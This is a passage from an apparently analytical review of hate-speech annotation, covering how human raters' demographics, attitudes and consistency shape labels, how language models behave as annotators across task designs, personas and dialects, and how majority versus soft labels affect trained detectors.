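The factor of 0.97 also doesn't show that white raters are even-handed. Most of the raters were white, so their answers largely determined which comments counted as "equally hateful". If they all underestimated attacks on Black people by the same amount, the model would show white raters as average and Black raters as unusually sensitive. Sachdeva and colleagues think the majority should learn from the minority, who have experience that others lack, but the model can't show whether that view is right.

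One reference comment insulted a Black woman in crude terms. Black raters found it more disrespectful, humiliating and hateful than white raters did, but the two groups mostly agreed about how violent it was. Another comment claimed that women have less need to be funny than men. Women found it more insulting than men did, but both groups mostly agreed that it was not hate speech. Asking only whether the comment was hate speech would have hidden the difference in how insulting they found it.

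Other characteristics also predicted which comments a rater judged more harshly. Liberals leaned further than conservatives towards harsher ratings of comments about Black people, as did women compared with men, and non-religious raters compared with Christians. Income and education made no clear difference. These characteristics were almost unrelated to being Black, so their effects don't just reflect race, but one characteristic may explain the apparent effect of another.

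### Stereotypes, age and personality

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* examined raters' beliefs about the groups that posts target. A politically balanced sample of 857 American adults rated a typical member of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals, on friendliness, helpfulness, violence and intelligence. They then judged 56 posts, seven about each group, that earlier raters had disagreed on.

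People gave more hate labels to posts about groups they considered more intelligent. Each extra point on the eight-point intelligence scale was associated with 3% more hate labels, or about 23% more from the lowest rating to the highest. The other three traits, which the researchers combined into a warmth score, had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that people tend to ignore attacks on groups they see as less capable. The intelligence ratings and hate labels could also both reflect a more general dislike of a group, but then warmth should have predicted hate labels too.

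The same researchers found the opposite pattern in 5,535 posts labelled by trained research assistants, who gave fewer hate labels to posts about groups associated with competence. The difference doesn't show that training reverses the effect of stereotypes. Here the researchers measured competence from how English texts use the groups' names, not from the assistants' own beliefs, and groups associated with competence may be attacked less often.

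*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* tested whether age and personality affect judgements. The researchers wrote 39 statements about a post, such as "This post encourages violence", and asked 170 people how well each applied to one hateful post and one neutral one. They dropped the statements that worked poorly and kept 13, which measured five aspects: violence, fear of a group, harmful impact, groundless accusation and moral violation.

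They then ran a series of checks comparing people aged 18 to 33 with older people. The first checks found no difference between the age groups in how closely each statement was tied to its aspect, or in the average answer given by people who saw the same amount of, say, violence in a post. The last check compared how widely individual answers scattered around the model's predictions, and it did find a difference.

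The researchers conclude that older people have different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations. Their results don't support this, because a difference in scatter can arise if one group answers less consistently. The study also included only 27 older people, and its two posts can't represent hate speech in general. The results for personality have similar problems.

### Noticing hate speech and minding it

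A low rating can mean that the rater didn't notice an attack or that they noticed it and didn't mind. *How social media users perceive different forms of online hate speech* distinguishes between these cases. The researchers watched 23 German-speaking people scroll through an invented social media feed that contained hate speech, then interviewed them about the content. People who used social media more tended to notice less hate speech and to be less indignant about it. Participants reacted most negatively to direct hate speech that could lead to prosecution, especially in images.

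Heavy users may have become used to hostile posts, or people who are not easily upset may spend more time on social media. Interviews at one point in time can't distinguish these explanations, and 23 people are too few for a reliable estimate of the difference. But instrument designers can still benefit from distinguishing raters who miss an attack from those who don't mind it, because pointing out coded language may help the first group and will do little for the second.

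Raters may also set their own opinion aside. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine crowd workers, who all did the work mainly for money. Several followed instructions they disagreed with, because a client can refuse to pay. One said that being subjective was "a big no-no". Another, who had worked on the platform for years, brought personal experience to the task and said, "I figure that's part of what you're paying for". If a project asks for raters' own views but doesn't make clear that it will pay for any honest answer, some will guess what the client wants to hear.

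### The same people, weeks later

Most of these studies asked each person about a given post only once, so they didn't measure how much one person's ratings of the same post vary. Differences between raters are evidence of different standards only to the extent that they exceed this variation.

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) measured how consistently people judge the same texts over time, in their first and second languages. They had native German speakers fluent in English judge 96 texts as hateful or not, half in each language. The same people judged the same texts again two to eight weeks later. The researchers analysed the judgements of the 22 people who completed both rounds and passed every attention check.

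| Comparison | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two different raters | 64.2% | 0.28 |
| One rater, both rounds | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Majority label, both rounds | 88.4% | 0.77 |

When raters judged the same item twice, they changed their answer in about a quarter of cases. Different raters disagreed in 35.8% of cases, only about ten percentage points more.

A little algebra shows what this ten-point gap means. Suppose that one rater has a probability p of calling a post hateful on any given day, and another has a probability q. The first will contradict themselves with a probability of 2p(1 − p), and the second with a probability of 2q(1 − q). The two will disagree with each other with a probability of p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If we subtract the average of the two self-contradiction rates from this, we get

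p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)²

The extra disagreement between raters is therefore the squared difference between their probabilities. Here it averages 0.358 − 0.255 = 0.103, so two raters' probabilities typically differed by about 0.32 (for example, 0.34 and 0.66), which is a substantial difference in standards. But 71% of the disagreement (0.255 ÷ 0.358) would have occurred even if each rater had been paired with a copy of themselves.

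As a rough estimate from the kappas, 28% of the variation in single answers comes from views of the posts that raters share, and another 21% (0.49 − 0.28) comes from differences between raters that last for weeks. The remaining 51% does not recur when the same rater judges the same post again.

With only 22 raters, these shares are uncertain. One person matched their own earlier answers only 20% of the time, although random clicking would have matched about 50%. This person may have used a much lower threshold in one round than in the other. Excluding this person raises the average match from 74.5% to about 77%. Real changes of mind also count as inconsistency here. Inconsistency did not keep growing between two and eight weeks, which suggests that most of it did not come from gradual changes in people's views, but there were few data points.

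The 25% figure agrees with the one Xu and Jurgens cite for other language tasks. But Abercrombie and colleagues mention a study in which experts, working under closer supervision, were more consistent when labelling abusive language, with a kappa of 0.89 between their first and second answers. Those experts apparently had a settled idea of what counted as abuse, while the 22 raters had a one-sentence definition and two examples.

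The majority label was much more stable than individual answers, but it agreed with the labels from the original collection on only 71.7% of the texts. If day-to-day inconsistency were the only cause of disagreement, the majority label from 22 people should have matched more often. The two groups probably understood the task differently, and the original labels may also contain errors.

The more raters disagreed with each other about a post, the more they tended to contradict themselves on it (a correlation of 0.62). Such posts are likely to be ambiguous or hard to judge. Abercrombie and colleagues looked for features, such as a post's length or whether it mentions a group, that would predict disagreement or inconsistency, but 96 posts were too few to find any.

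### A second language

People matched their earlier answers slightly more often when a text appeared in English in one round and in German in the other (76.9%) than when the language stayed the same (72.3%). Abercrombie and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people tend to feel swear words less strongly in a second language.

It would be odd if translating a text made people rate it more consistently. The analysis treats the change of language as a property of each text, so it seems to compare two different sets of texts, and those that changed language may have been easier to judge. Changing the language of each text for only half the raters would have avoided this problem. The result makes a very large effect of language unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

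### How much a rater's background explains

If only about 21% of the variation in single answers comes from lasting differences between raters, as the repeat ratings suggest, then raters' age, politics and attitudes together can't explain more than that. A rater's average rating over many posts is easier to predict, because the rater's inconsistencies partly cancel out.

Demographics seem to explain only a small part of these lasting differences. In the first task of the misogyny study, women marked 42.4% of tweets as hate speech and men marked 31.4%, but gender accounts for only about 7% of the variation between raters because raters of the same gender also varied widely. In the second task, the difference between men and women was not significant, and political leaning accounts for about 12% of the variation. Sachdeva and colleagues found that Black raters and white raters each agreed among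 themselves about as much as any group of raters did. A team that recruits only Black raters may get different average ratings, but those raters will probably still disagree with one another.

Attitudes usually predict ratings better. In the Austrian survey, the second rating correlated at 0.36 with belief in equality and at −0.32 with anti-migrant attitudes, so each alone accounts for 10% to 13% of the variation in that rating. But this comparison favours attitudes, because the attitude questions are closer to the ratings. Whether someone thinks immigrants threaten society already partly indicates how serious they consider attacks on immigrants. A questionnaire on attitudes to immigrants may also be a poor predictor of how the same person judges posts about women.

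Raters' demographics can also have a small effect on average but a larger one on particular posts. If Black raters are stricter than white raters about attacks on Black people and more lenient about attacks on white people, the two differences may cancel out, so that race seems to make no difference overall. A platform that wants to protect a particular group therefore needs to check the ratings of posts about that group separately.

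None of these comparisons shows what would happen if a rater's attitudes changed. Prejudiced people may give low ratings because of their prejudice, or because they hear hateful language so often from the people around them that they no longer notice it. Adjusting for age or education doesn't remove unmeasured influences like this one.

Researchers can't assign people a race or life experience, but they can change the target of a post and keep every other word the same. If they randomly assign raters to the versions, the difference in average ratings shows the effect of the target. If prejudiced raters react differently to the change, prejudice still may not be the reason, because these raters may differ from others in many ways. To test whether prejudice is the reason, researchers would have to change the attitude itself, for example by randomly assigning some raters to a programme that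 reduces prejudice and checking whether their ratings change more than those of the other raters.

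## Language models as raters

People who judge a text twice, a few weeks apart, change their answer about a quarter of the time. A language model usually gives the same answer both times, and it costs very little. Reiter and colleagues paid $12.33 to have GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, label 3,000 tweets three times. Research teams therefore increasingly use models in place of people, although a consistent model may still be too strict or too lenient, or may answer differently when the question changes.

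### The same tweets in twelve task designs

Reiter and colleagues used the tweets on which Kern and colleagues had compared five screen layouts. Seven models labelled each tweet for offensive language and for hate speech: GPT-5.4, the older GPT-4o-mini, three Llama models from Meta and two models from the French company Mistral. The definitions stayed the same, but the researchers varied three features of the task:

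- whether the model received both questions in one request (offence first or hate first) or in separate requests
- whether it received one tweet at a time or six
- whether it also had to state its confidence in each label, from 0% to 100%

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 designs. Each model completed each design three times, giving about 756,000 labels per question.

| Comparison | Median kappa |
|---|---|
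| Same model and design, three runs | 0.91 |
| Same model, two different designs | 0.76 |
| Model and the majority label from people | 0.54 |

To compare designs, the researchers used each model's most common answer from the three runs, which removes some chance variation. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 therefore probably understates the effect of changing the design. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was much less consistent than the others, with kappas as low as 0.19 between runs of the same design.

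The models' labels differ from people's about as much as the labels of two small groups of people differ from each other, or somewhat more. The models' agreement with people was 0.54, and majority labels from people using different layouts also agreed only moderately, with alphas of 0.48 to 0.74.

The models labelled between 14.5% and 53.0% of the tweets as hate speech across the 84 combinations of model and design, a far wider range than the 26.8% to 33.5% across the five layouts used with human raters. Averaged over designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

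The same design change can also have opposite effects on two models. The table gives the effects as percentage-point changes in the share of hate speech.

| Change in design | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions together, offence first, instead of separately | +2.3 | −5.5 (GPT-4o-mini) | +11.7 (Mistral Large 3) |
| Both questions together, hate first, instead of separately | −0.7 | −8.8 (Llama 3.1 8B) | +3.8 (Llama 4) |
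| Asking for confidence | −1.0 | −12.3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | +2.7 (Llama 4) |
| Six tweets at a time instead of one | +1.8 | −4.2 (Llama 3.1 70B) | +11.0 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

A team therefore can't correct for a design by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Sending six tweets at a time cuts the cost by about 76%, but its average effect of 1.8 points is a poor guide to its effect on any one model.

### How much worse than people?

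Reiter and colleagues report that task design and model choice together make the variance of the estimated share of hate speech 110.6 times what it would be from sampling 3,000 tweets alone. For offensive language, the variance is 76.7 times as large. Without model choice, the multiples fall to 45.5 for hate speech and 57.7 for offensive language.

The multiples also depend on the number of tweets, because a larger sample reduces sampling error but not the effect of the design. With 300 tweets instead of 3,000, the same differences between models and designs would give a multiple of about 12 for hate speech instead of 110.6. Percentage points are easier to interpret. The 95% margin of error for the share of hate speech is 1.7 points if we count only sampling error and 17.7 points if we also count the differences between models and designs.

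The fairest comparison with people leaves out model choice and the designs that asked for confidence, since the human raters were not asked for theirs. On that basis, the share of posts rated as hate speech had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points across designs for models and 2.7 across layouts for people. For offensive language, the standard deviations were 4.6 and 3.3 points.

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Large 3 seem to account for most of the gap. If we combine the published effects of question structure and batching for each model, these two each have a standard deviation of more than 7 points for hate speech. The other five have standard deviations between 2 and 3.5 points, close to the human figure. This calculation is rough because it ignores interactions between question structure and batching. The human figure also includes some chance variation, because different people used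 each layout.

Putting both questions together lowered the share of posts that people labeled as offensive language by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7. This comparison is also inexact because people saw both options on one screen and could tick one and move on, whereas the models had to return a label for each question. Still, Reiter and colleagues are right that a team can't learn how a model will react by testing a design on people.

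### What stated confidence tracks

If a model's stated confidence is meaningful, the labels it gives with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Testing this for hate speech requires deciding what counts as right. Reiter and colleagues compared confidence with four kinds of agreement. The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and agreement, where 0 is a perfect match.

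| Agreement with | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same design | 0.096 | 0.074 |
| The same model under another design | 0.059 | 0.050 |
| One human rater | 0.163 | 0.218 |
| The human majority label | 0.111 | 0.160 |

The models' stated confidence matched their own answers better than it matched people's answers. It matched answers under other designs best, but this may be partly coincidence. If models repeat their answers more often than their stated confidence implies, that confidence will be closer to the rate of agreement between designs simply because that rate is lower.

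A small average gap is also of limited use for finding doubtful labels. If a model gave every tweet a confidence of 90% and 90% of its labels stayed the same, there would be no gap, but nobody could tell from its confidence which labels would change. The researchers also calculated how often a tweet whose label changed between designs had lower confidence than one whose label didn't. For hate speech, this happened 68% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B and 93% with GPT-5.4, compared with 50% expected by chance.

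Low confidence is thus a useful sign that a label depends on the design, at least with the better models. A team cannot use it to estimate what share of tweets would count as hate speech under another design, because the doubtful labels could all change in the same direction. The design also affects confidence. Stated confidence was lower for all seven models when they received six tweets at once, by an average of 6.6 points for offensive language. A rule such as "check everything below 85%" would therefore select different tweets depending on how many the team sent at once.

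### Nine models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with people by giving the models the Berkeley project's ten questions. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then used the Rasch model to estimate each language model's severity.

On the project's 70 reference comments, all nine models had lower severity than the median human rater, so they chose the more hateful options more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to people, at −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, at −1.27. Where a rater with a severity of 0 would be equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring options, GPT-5.4 would choose the more hateful one 54% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 78% of the time.

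The researchers also tested a larger set of 33 models on the reference comments. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to flag less. The correlation between capability and severity was 0.52, so capability accounts for about 27% of the variation in severity. Capability may not be the cause, because more capable models are usually newer and their developers may have trained them differently. Many of the 33 models also come from the same few companies, so they are not independent examples.

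Other studies also find that models flag more texts than people do. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with a benchmark's original ones. For 748 texts, the model's label was hateful when the original label was not, and the reverse was true for 270. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), three other models also tended to give more serious labels than people did.

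But in the study by Reiter and colleagues, GPT-5.4 labelled fewer tweets as hate speech than people did (18.6%, compared with an average of 30.0%). This may be because the task had a separate category for offensive language, which the Berkeley questions lack. GPT-5.4 may have put crude tweets in that category when many people called them hate speech. If so, a team that measures a model's strictness with one instrument can't assume it will be the same with another.

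### Broad and strict at once

A single severity estimate for each model also leaves out large differences between questions. All nine models answered "yes" to the overall hate speech question more readily than their severity would predict. They were generally stricter than predicted on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

For example, one comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. Of the human raters, 65.2% rated it as dehumanising its target, but only two of the nine models did. Another comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models rated it as violent, but 75% of people also rated it as calling for mass killing, compared with one of the nine models.

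Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models take the severe questions more literally. They also suspect that safety training leads models to label almost any negative language near a group's name as hate speech. But literal reading alone might explain both results. The hate speech question defines the term as hostile language aimed at people because of their characteristics, "especially when the group is unnecessarily labeled", and many merely rude comments fit that definition.

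People's answers were also not obviously better than the models'. Some people may have said yes to the question about mass killing because they found a comment appalling, rather than because it called for the deliberate killing of a large group. The models' answers could be more useful to a team that wants to know what a comment advocates, though they would be less useful to one that wants to know how people react.

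### Agreement between models

The nine models agreed with one another more than people did on most questions. The table gives ordinal alphas for four of the questions on the 70 reference comments. The last column shows how well each model agreed with the median human answer, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Question | Alpha, people | Alpha, models | Models with median human |
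|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Hate speech | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

On the overall hate speech question, models agreed with one another almost as closely as on any other question, but they agreed with people less than on any other. A team that kept only the labels on which several models agreed could be confident that another model would give much the same labels, but not that people would.

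Some answer options also did not work, even though the models' ratings agreed closely. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were out of order, as people's had been in the Berkeley project, so the problem probably lies as much in the questions as in the models.

Models and people ranked the comments similarly despite these differences. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' answers alone, its scores for 5,990 comments had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the scores based on people's answers. Models and people mainly disagreed about where to set the cutoffs, as different groups of people do.

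*Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* seems to contradict this. It reports that smaller and larger versions of two older model families gave "systematically inverted" answers about respect, sentiment and hate speech, but matched people well on insults, humiliation and attacks. A difference in numbering may explain the inversion. In the Berkeley questionnaire, the options for the three "inverted" questions start at the hateful end ("strongly disrespectful", "strongly negative" and "yes"), while the options for the other three end there. If the human answers are already coded from least to most hateful, numbering the models' answers in the order shown will produce negative correlations for the three "inverted" questions.

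### Question order and the group attacked

Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the first eight of the ten questions, so that mass killing came first and sentiment eighth. The questions about attacks and hate speech stayed at the end. The change significantly affected only the four models with the lowest capability scores: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. All four became less likely to choose the more hateful option. A 50% chance of choosing it would have fallen to 43% for MiniMax M2.5 and to 35% for GPT-OSS 120B.

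This looks like the contrast effect in people. But a model's later answers may also tend to be consistent with its earlier ones, and starting with the question about mass killing produces many early answers of "disagree". The reversed version also dropped an example from the question about dehumanisation, although that alone is unlikely to explain a shift across the whole questionnaire.

Asking each question in a separate request mostly preserved the models' ranking by severity, except that MiniMax M2.5 went from −0.40 to −1.03, a bigger change than reversing the order had caused.

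The models' thresholds also varied with the group a comment attacked. The researchers estimated a separate adjustment for each pairing of the nine models and 14 groups, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They were generally stricter about what counted as an attack on gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds than expected and the less capable models had lower ones.

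"Expected" here means expected from the human ratings, which came mostly from white Americans. The results therefore show that models treat some groups differently than people do, but not which of them is biased. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared models across 125 groups and found that the models also differ systematically from one another in their threshold for calling a post hate speech.

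### Old ratings as a yardstick

Both main studies found that the wording and arrangement of a task can change a model's ratings, and that agreement among a model's own runs, or between models, is little evidence of agreement with people. In both, GPT-5.4 was among the models whose ratings changed least. Weaker models' ratings tended to change more, although Mistral Large 3, a large model, was also sensitive to such changes.

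Both studies compare recent models with ratings by online workers in the United States, collected in 2019 for the Berkeley comments and in 2022 for the tweets. Some words may have become more or less acceptable since then, and people elsewhere may judge them differently. Part of the gap between models and people could therefore come from changes in judgment between 2019 and 2026, or from differences between crowd workers and the public. To find out, researchers would need to have people rate the same posts again.

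The results may also overstate how closely the models' ratings would match people's on new posts. Both collections are public, so the models' training data may have included some of the posts with their labels.

### Dialect

A model can reproduce human prejudice even if its answers are consistent. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models pairs of messages with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Eighteen of the models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average increase across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 were also more likely to label these versions as expressing anger.

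The test measured toxicity rather than hatefulness, and it used only 20 pairs of messages. Running each model 50 times made the results for those pairs more precise but didn't add new texts. Törnberg also created the African American versions by systematically applying features of the dialect, so they may contain more of those features than ordinary messages do. Even so, a majority vote among several models won't remove a tendency that appears in 18 models from many companies.

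The dialect affected ratings more than an explicit sign of race did in a separate experiment. When Törnberg put typically Black or white first names into otherwise identical descriptions of people, 18 models rated those with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was only 1.2 points. Developers may have trained models to ignore names, whose effect is easier to test for than that of dialect.

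Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven collections, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put tweets in African American English into categories such as hate or abuse more often than tweets in standard English. Differences in content could explain this, but the classifiers also wrongly flagged harmless tweets more often when they were in the dialect. Telling the labelling models about the dialect increased the rate at which these tweets were flagged.

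### Models playing different people

If one model's ratings are too uniform to represent the public, a team might ask it to answer as a persona, such as a Christian, a young woman or a conservative. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, gave a model called Solar the characteristics of each human rater in the Berkeley data in turn and had it rate every post that person had rated.

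They then compared raters with and without a given characteristic across 1,950 combinations of characteristic and target group. The difference was significant in 900 combinations for people, but in only 65 for the personas. In the 36 combinations where both differences were significant, the human and persona differences were unrelated in direction and strength (a correlation of −0.105). Three other models did no better.

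The 900 figure probably exaggerates how much people's backgrounds matter. Each person gave about 17 ratings, so in a small group one unusually strict rater can look like a difference between groups. Using one model to play all the raters removes this individual variation. But this would not explain why the differences that did appear among personas did not match those among people. All four models were also small, and Solar's labels without a persona matched the human standard only 66% of the time.

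*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* found that larger models also changed little when given a persona. Personas of different ages agreed closely (alpha of 0.86 for GPT-OSS 120B and 0.87 for Mistral Medium), and models flagged too much with or without a persona. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models used only some of the characteristics they were given and tended towards an overall view.

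Personas can also disagree with each other more than the human groups they represent do. In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) compared the majority labels of pairs of human groups, such as Christians and atheists, with the labels of matching personas. The table gives the kappa between the two groups in each pair.

| Pair | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemo 12B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
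| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

Nemo's personas disagree about as much as people do for every pair except liberals and conservatives. But they may disagree about different posts than people do, and the stricter persona may not match the stricter group. Piot and Parapar also left out all human answers of "unclear", which probably made people appear to agree more.

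The human figures for different pairs are also hard to compare. The comparison of liberals and conservatives used only 96 comments, and up to 70 of these could be the reference comments, which hundreds of people had rated. The majorities of large groups will naturally agree on clear examples like these. For most other comments, a group's "majority" may be just one or two people.

Adding more characteristics to a persona can reduce a model's agreement with human raters, according to *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026). In that paper, mentioning whether a rater was LGBTQ did raise a Qwen model's agreement with human toxicity ratings, from a kappa of 0.157 to 0.246, but this is still low.

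### Predicting how people will split

A team can ask a model what share of people would call a post hateful, instead of having it play many people. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with asking for a label ten times and counting the answers. Asking directly for the share predicted disagreement better in 95% of 120 comparisons, which covered hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. This makes sense because most models rarely change their answer between runs, and any variation mostly reflects the model's own uncertainty rather than the range of opinion among people.

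For hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged 0.36 to 0.42 across models, depending on the method. A much smaller model reached 0.55 after training on thousands of human ratings. Zhang and Çöltekin had obtained 0.42 to 0.45 with trained networks on a different dataset.

Across all tasks, models with extensive training in reasoning did worse than ordinary ones when people were sharply divided. In a sample of 40 posts, Ni and colleagues found that the reasoning model's output usually treated the guidelines as something everyone would apply in the same way, while the ordinary model's output took people's different backgrounds into account. For hate speech alone, the results were mixed. On the most divided posts, reasoning models' estimates of the share of "yes" answers were off by an average of 22 percentage points. Ordinary models' estimates were off by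 23 points, or 21 when the researchers asked the models to think step by step.

None of these results is impressive. The researchers had chosen posts on which between a third and two thirds of raters said "yes", so a constant estimate of 50% would never have been more than 17 points off. In practice, no one would know in advance which posts were divisive, but the comparison shows that the models' estimates added little once that was known.

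Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that under some conditions models can estimate a group's view more accurately than human raters can, even raters who belong to that group. Suppose 60% of a group would call a post hateful. One member's answer, used as an estimate of that share, counts as either 0% or 100%, so it is off by at least 40 points. The average of 11 members' answers is typically off by about 15 points, so a model that estimates 75% is about as accurate as 11 people.

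However, sampling more people brings the average closer to 60%, while asking the model again will probably produce another estimate near 75%. A team also needs ratings from enough people to tell whether a model is off by 15 points or 40.

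## What rater disagreement does to automated detectors

A majority label does not show how raters split over a post, but when a detector is trained on such labels, the split still affects its scores, errors and reported accuracy.

### From five votes to one label

Suppose five raters judge two posts. All five call post A hateful, but only three say the same of post B. Both posts get the majority label "hateful", which the training software stores as 1. The software then adjusts the detector to reduce a penalty, usually −log(p), where p is the detector's estimated probability that the post is hateful. The penalty reaches zero only when p is 1, so training pushes the detector towards certainty equally hard for both posts, even though the raters split 3–2 on post B.

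With soft labels, the target for post B is 0.6 and the penalty is −0.6 × log(p) − 0.4 × log(1 − p). The penalty is smallest when p is 0.6.

A detector learns from many similar posts, and the majority of raters may call some of them hateful and others not. If it learned perfectly from soft labels, its score for a post would be the share of the public that would call the post hateful, whereas with majority labels it would be the probability that most of a random panel of five would call it hateful.

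| Share of the public that says "hateful" | Score after training on soft labels | Score after training on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Majority-label scores are more extreme than soft-label scores, but both cross 0.5 at the same point. A platform that uses 0.5 as its cut-off would make the same decisions with either detector, so soft labels may do little for accuracy even if they work exactly as intended. The choice of labels matters more at other cut-offs. To delete only posts that at least 80% of people would call hateful, the platform needs a cut-off of 0.80 with soft labels and 0.94 with majority labels.

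Disagreement among raters also limits a detector's measured accuracy. If 60% of the public would call a post hateful, the best guess is "hateful", but the majority of a randomly chosen panel of five will disagree with that label 32% of the time. If half the test posts are like this and everybody agrees about the rest, even a detector that always matches the majority view of the public will score only about 84%.

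### Disputed posts in HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examined this problem in HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. On 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed test posts, the workers were split only between "hateful" and "offensive".

The researchers conclude that disagreement is concentrated at the boundary between "offensive" and "hateful" because people have different thresholds for hate. Different thresholds are plausible, but it is less clear that disagreement is concentrated there. On the other 57.4% of disputed posts, at least one worker chose "normal", so workers more often disagreed about whether anything was wrong with the post at all. The researchers' significance test compares how often workers disagreed about posts with each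 majority label (67.9% for offensive posts, 50.5% for hateful ones and 35.5% for normal ones) and does not test the 42.6% figure. Offensive posts may have the highest rate simply because "offensive" lies between the other two labels, so workers can depart from it in either direction.

HateXplain's workers also highlighted the words that justified their labels. For posts that some workers labeled "hateful" and others "offensive", the researchers measured the overlap between each pair of workers by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had. The overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. Workers who disagreed had therefore mostly noticed the same words. This is some evidence against careless reading, but it is not conclusive, because even a hurried worker will highlight the slur in a short post.

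The researchers then trained BERT in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each of 106 workers, averaging these outputs to get a prediction.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, undisputed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
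| Accuracy, disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on hateful/offensive splits | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Overall accuracy was 69%, but it differed by 22 percentage points between undisputed and disputed posts. The researchers argue that majority voting presents a contested judgement as a fact, which makes detectors too certain. The confidence figures fit this argument, since the detector trained on majority labels was the most confident when it was wrong.

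The accuracy gap is weaker evidence against majority voting. All three detectors were scored against the majority label, and on every disputed post one of the three workers had chosen a different label. A worker picked at random from the three would match the majority only 67% of the time, so the first detector's 58% is not as poor as it sounds. Its answer matched the outvoted worker on another 29.1% of disputed posts. Its clearest errors are the remaining 13%, where it matched none of the workers.

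The third detector's low confidence isn't necessarily an improvement either. Averaging 106 outputs tends to pull scores towards the middle on every post. Confidence is a useful warning only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and the paper reports it only for wrong answers.

The researchers recommend changing how teams collect labels, for example by replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale from 1 to 5. They predict that this would reduce disagreement and narrow the accuracy gap, but they did not test it, and the six-point scale in the German survey gives little reason for optimism. They also recommend recruiting raters from the groups that posts attack and giving them fair pay, content warnings and mental health support, because the work exposes them to abuse aimed at themselves.

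### Should a team discard disputed posts?

Some teams avoid rater disagreement by training detectors only on posts that raters agree about. In *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025) tested this approach on 11,021 Turkish tweets about refugees, the Israel–Palestine conflict, Greece, ethnic and religious minorities, and LGBTQ+ people. Three raters sorted each tweet into one or more of six categories: no hate speech, discrimination, exaggeration or generalisation, using an identity as an insult, swearing or dehumanisation, and threats.

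The researchers trained a Turkish version of BERT on several sets of labels. The table gives the macro F1, in percent, for the simplest task, deciding between "hate speech" and "not hate speech".

| Training tweets | Test on unanimous tweets | Test on all tweets with a clear majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous only | 88.0 | 73.2 |
| Clear majority | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| All, with ties counted as not hateful | 90.6 | 82.2 |
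| All, with ties counted as hateful | 83.5 | 83.6 |

A team that discarded disputed tweets from both training and testing would report a score of 88.0. On a test that includes disputed tweets, the same detector scores 73.2, ten points less than a detector that was also trained on them.

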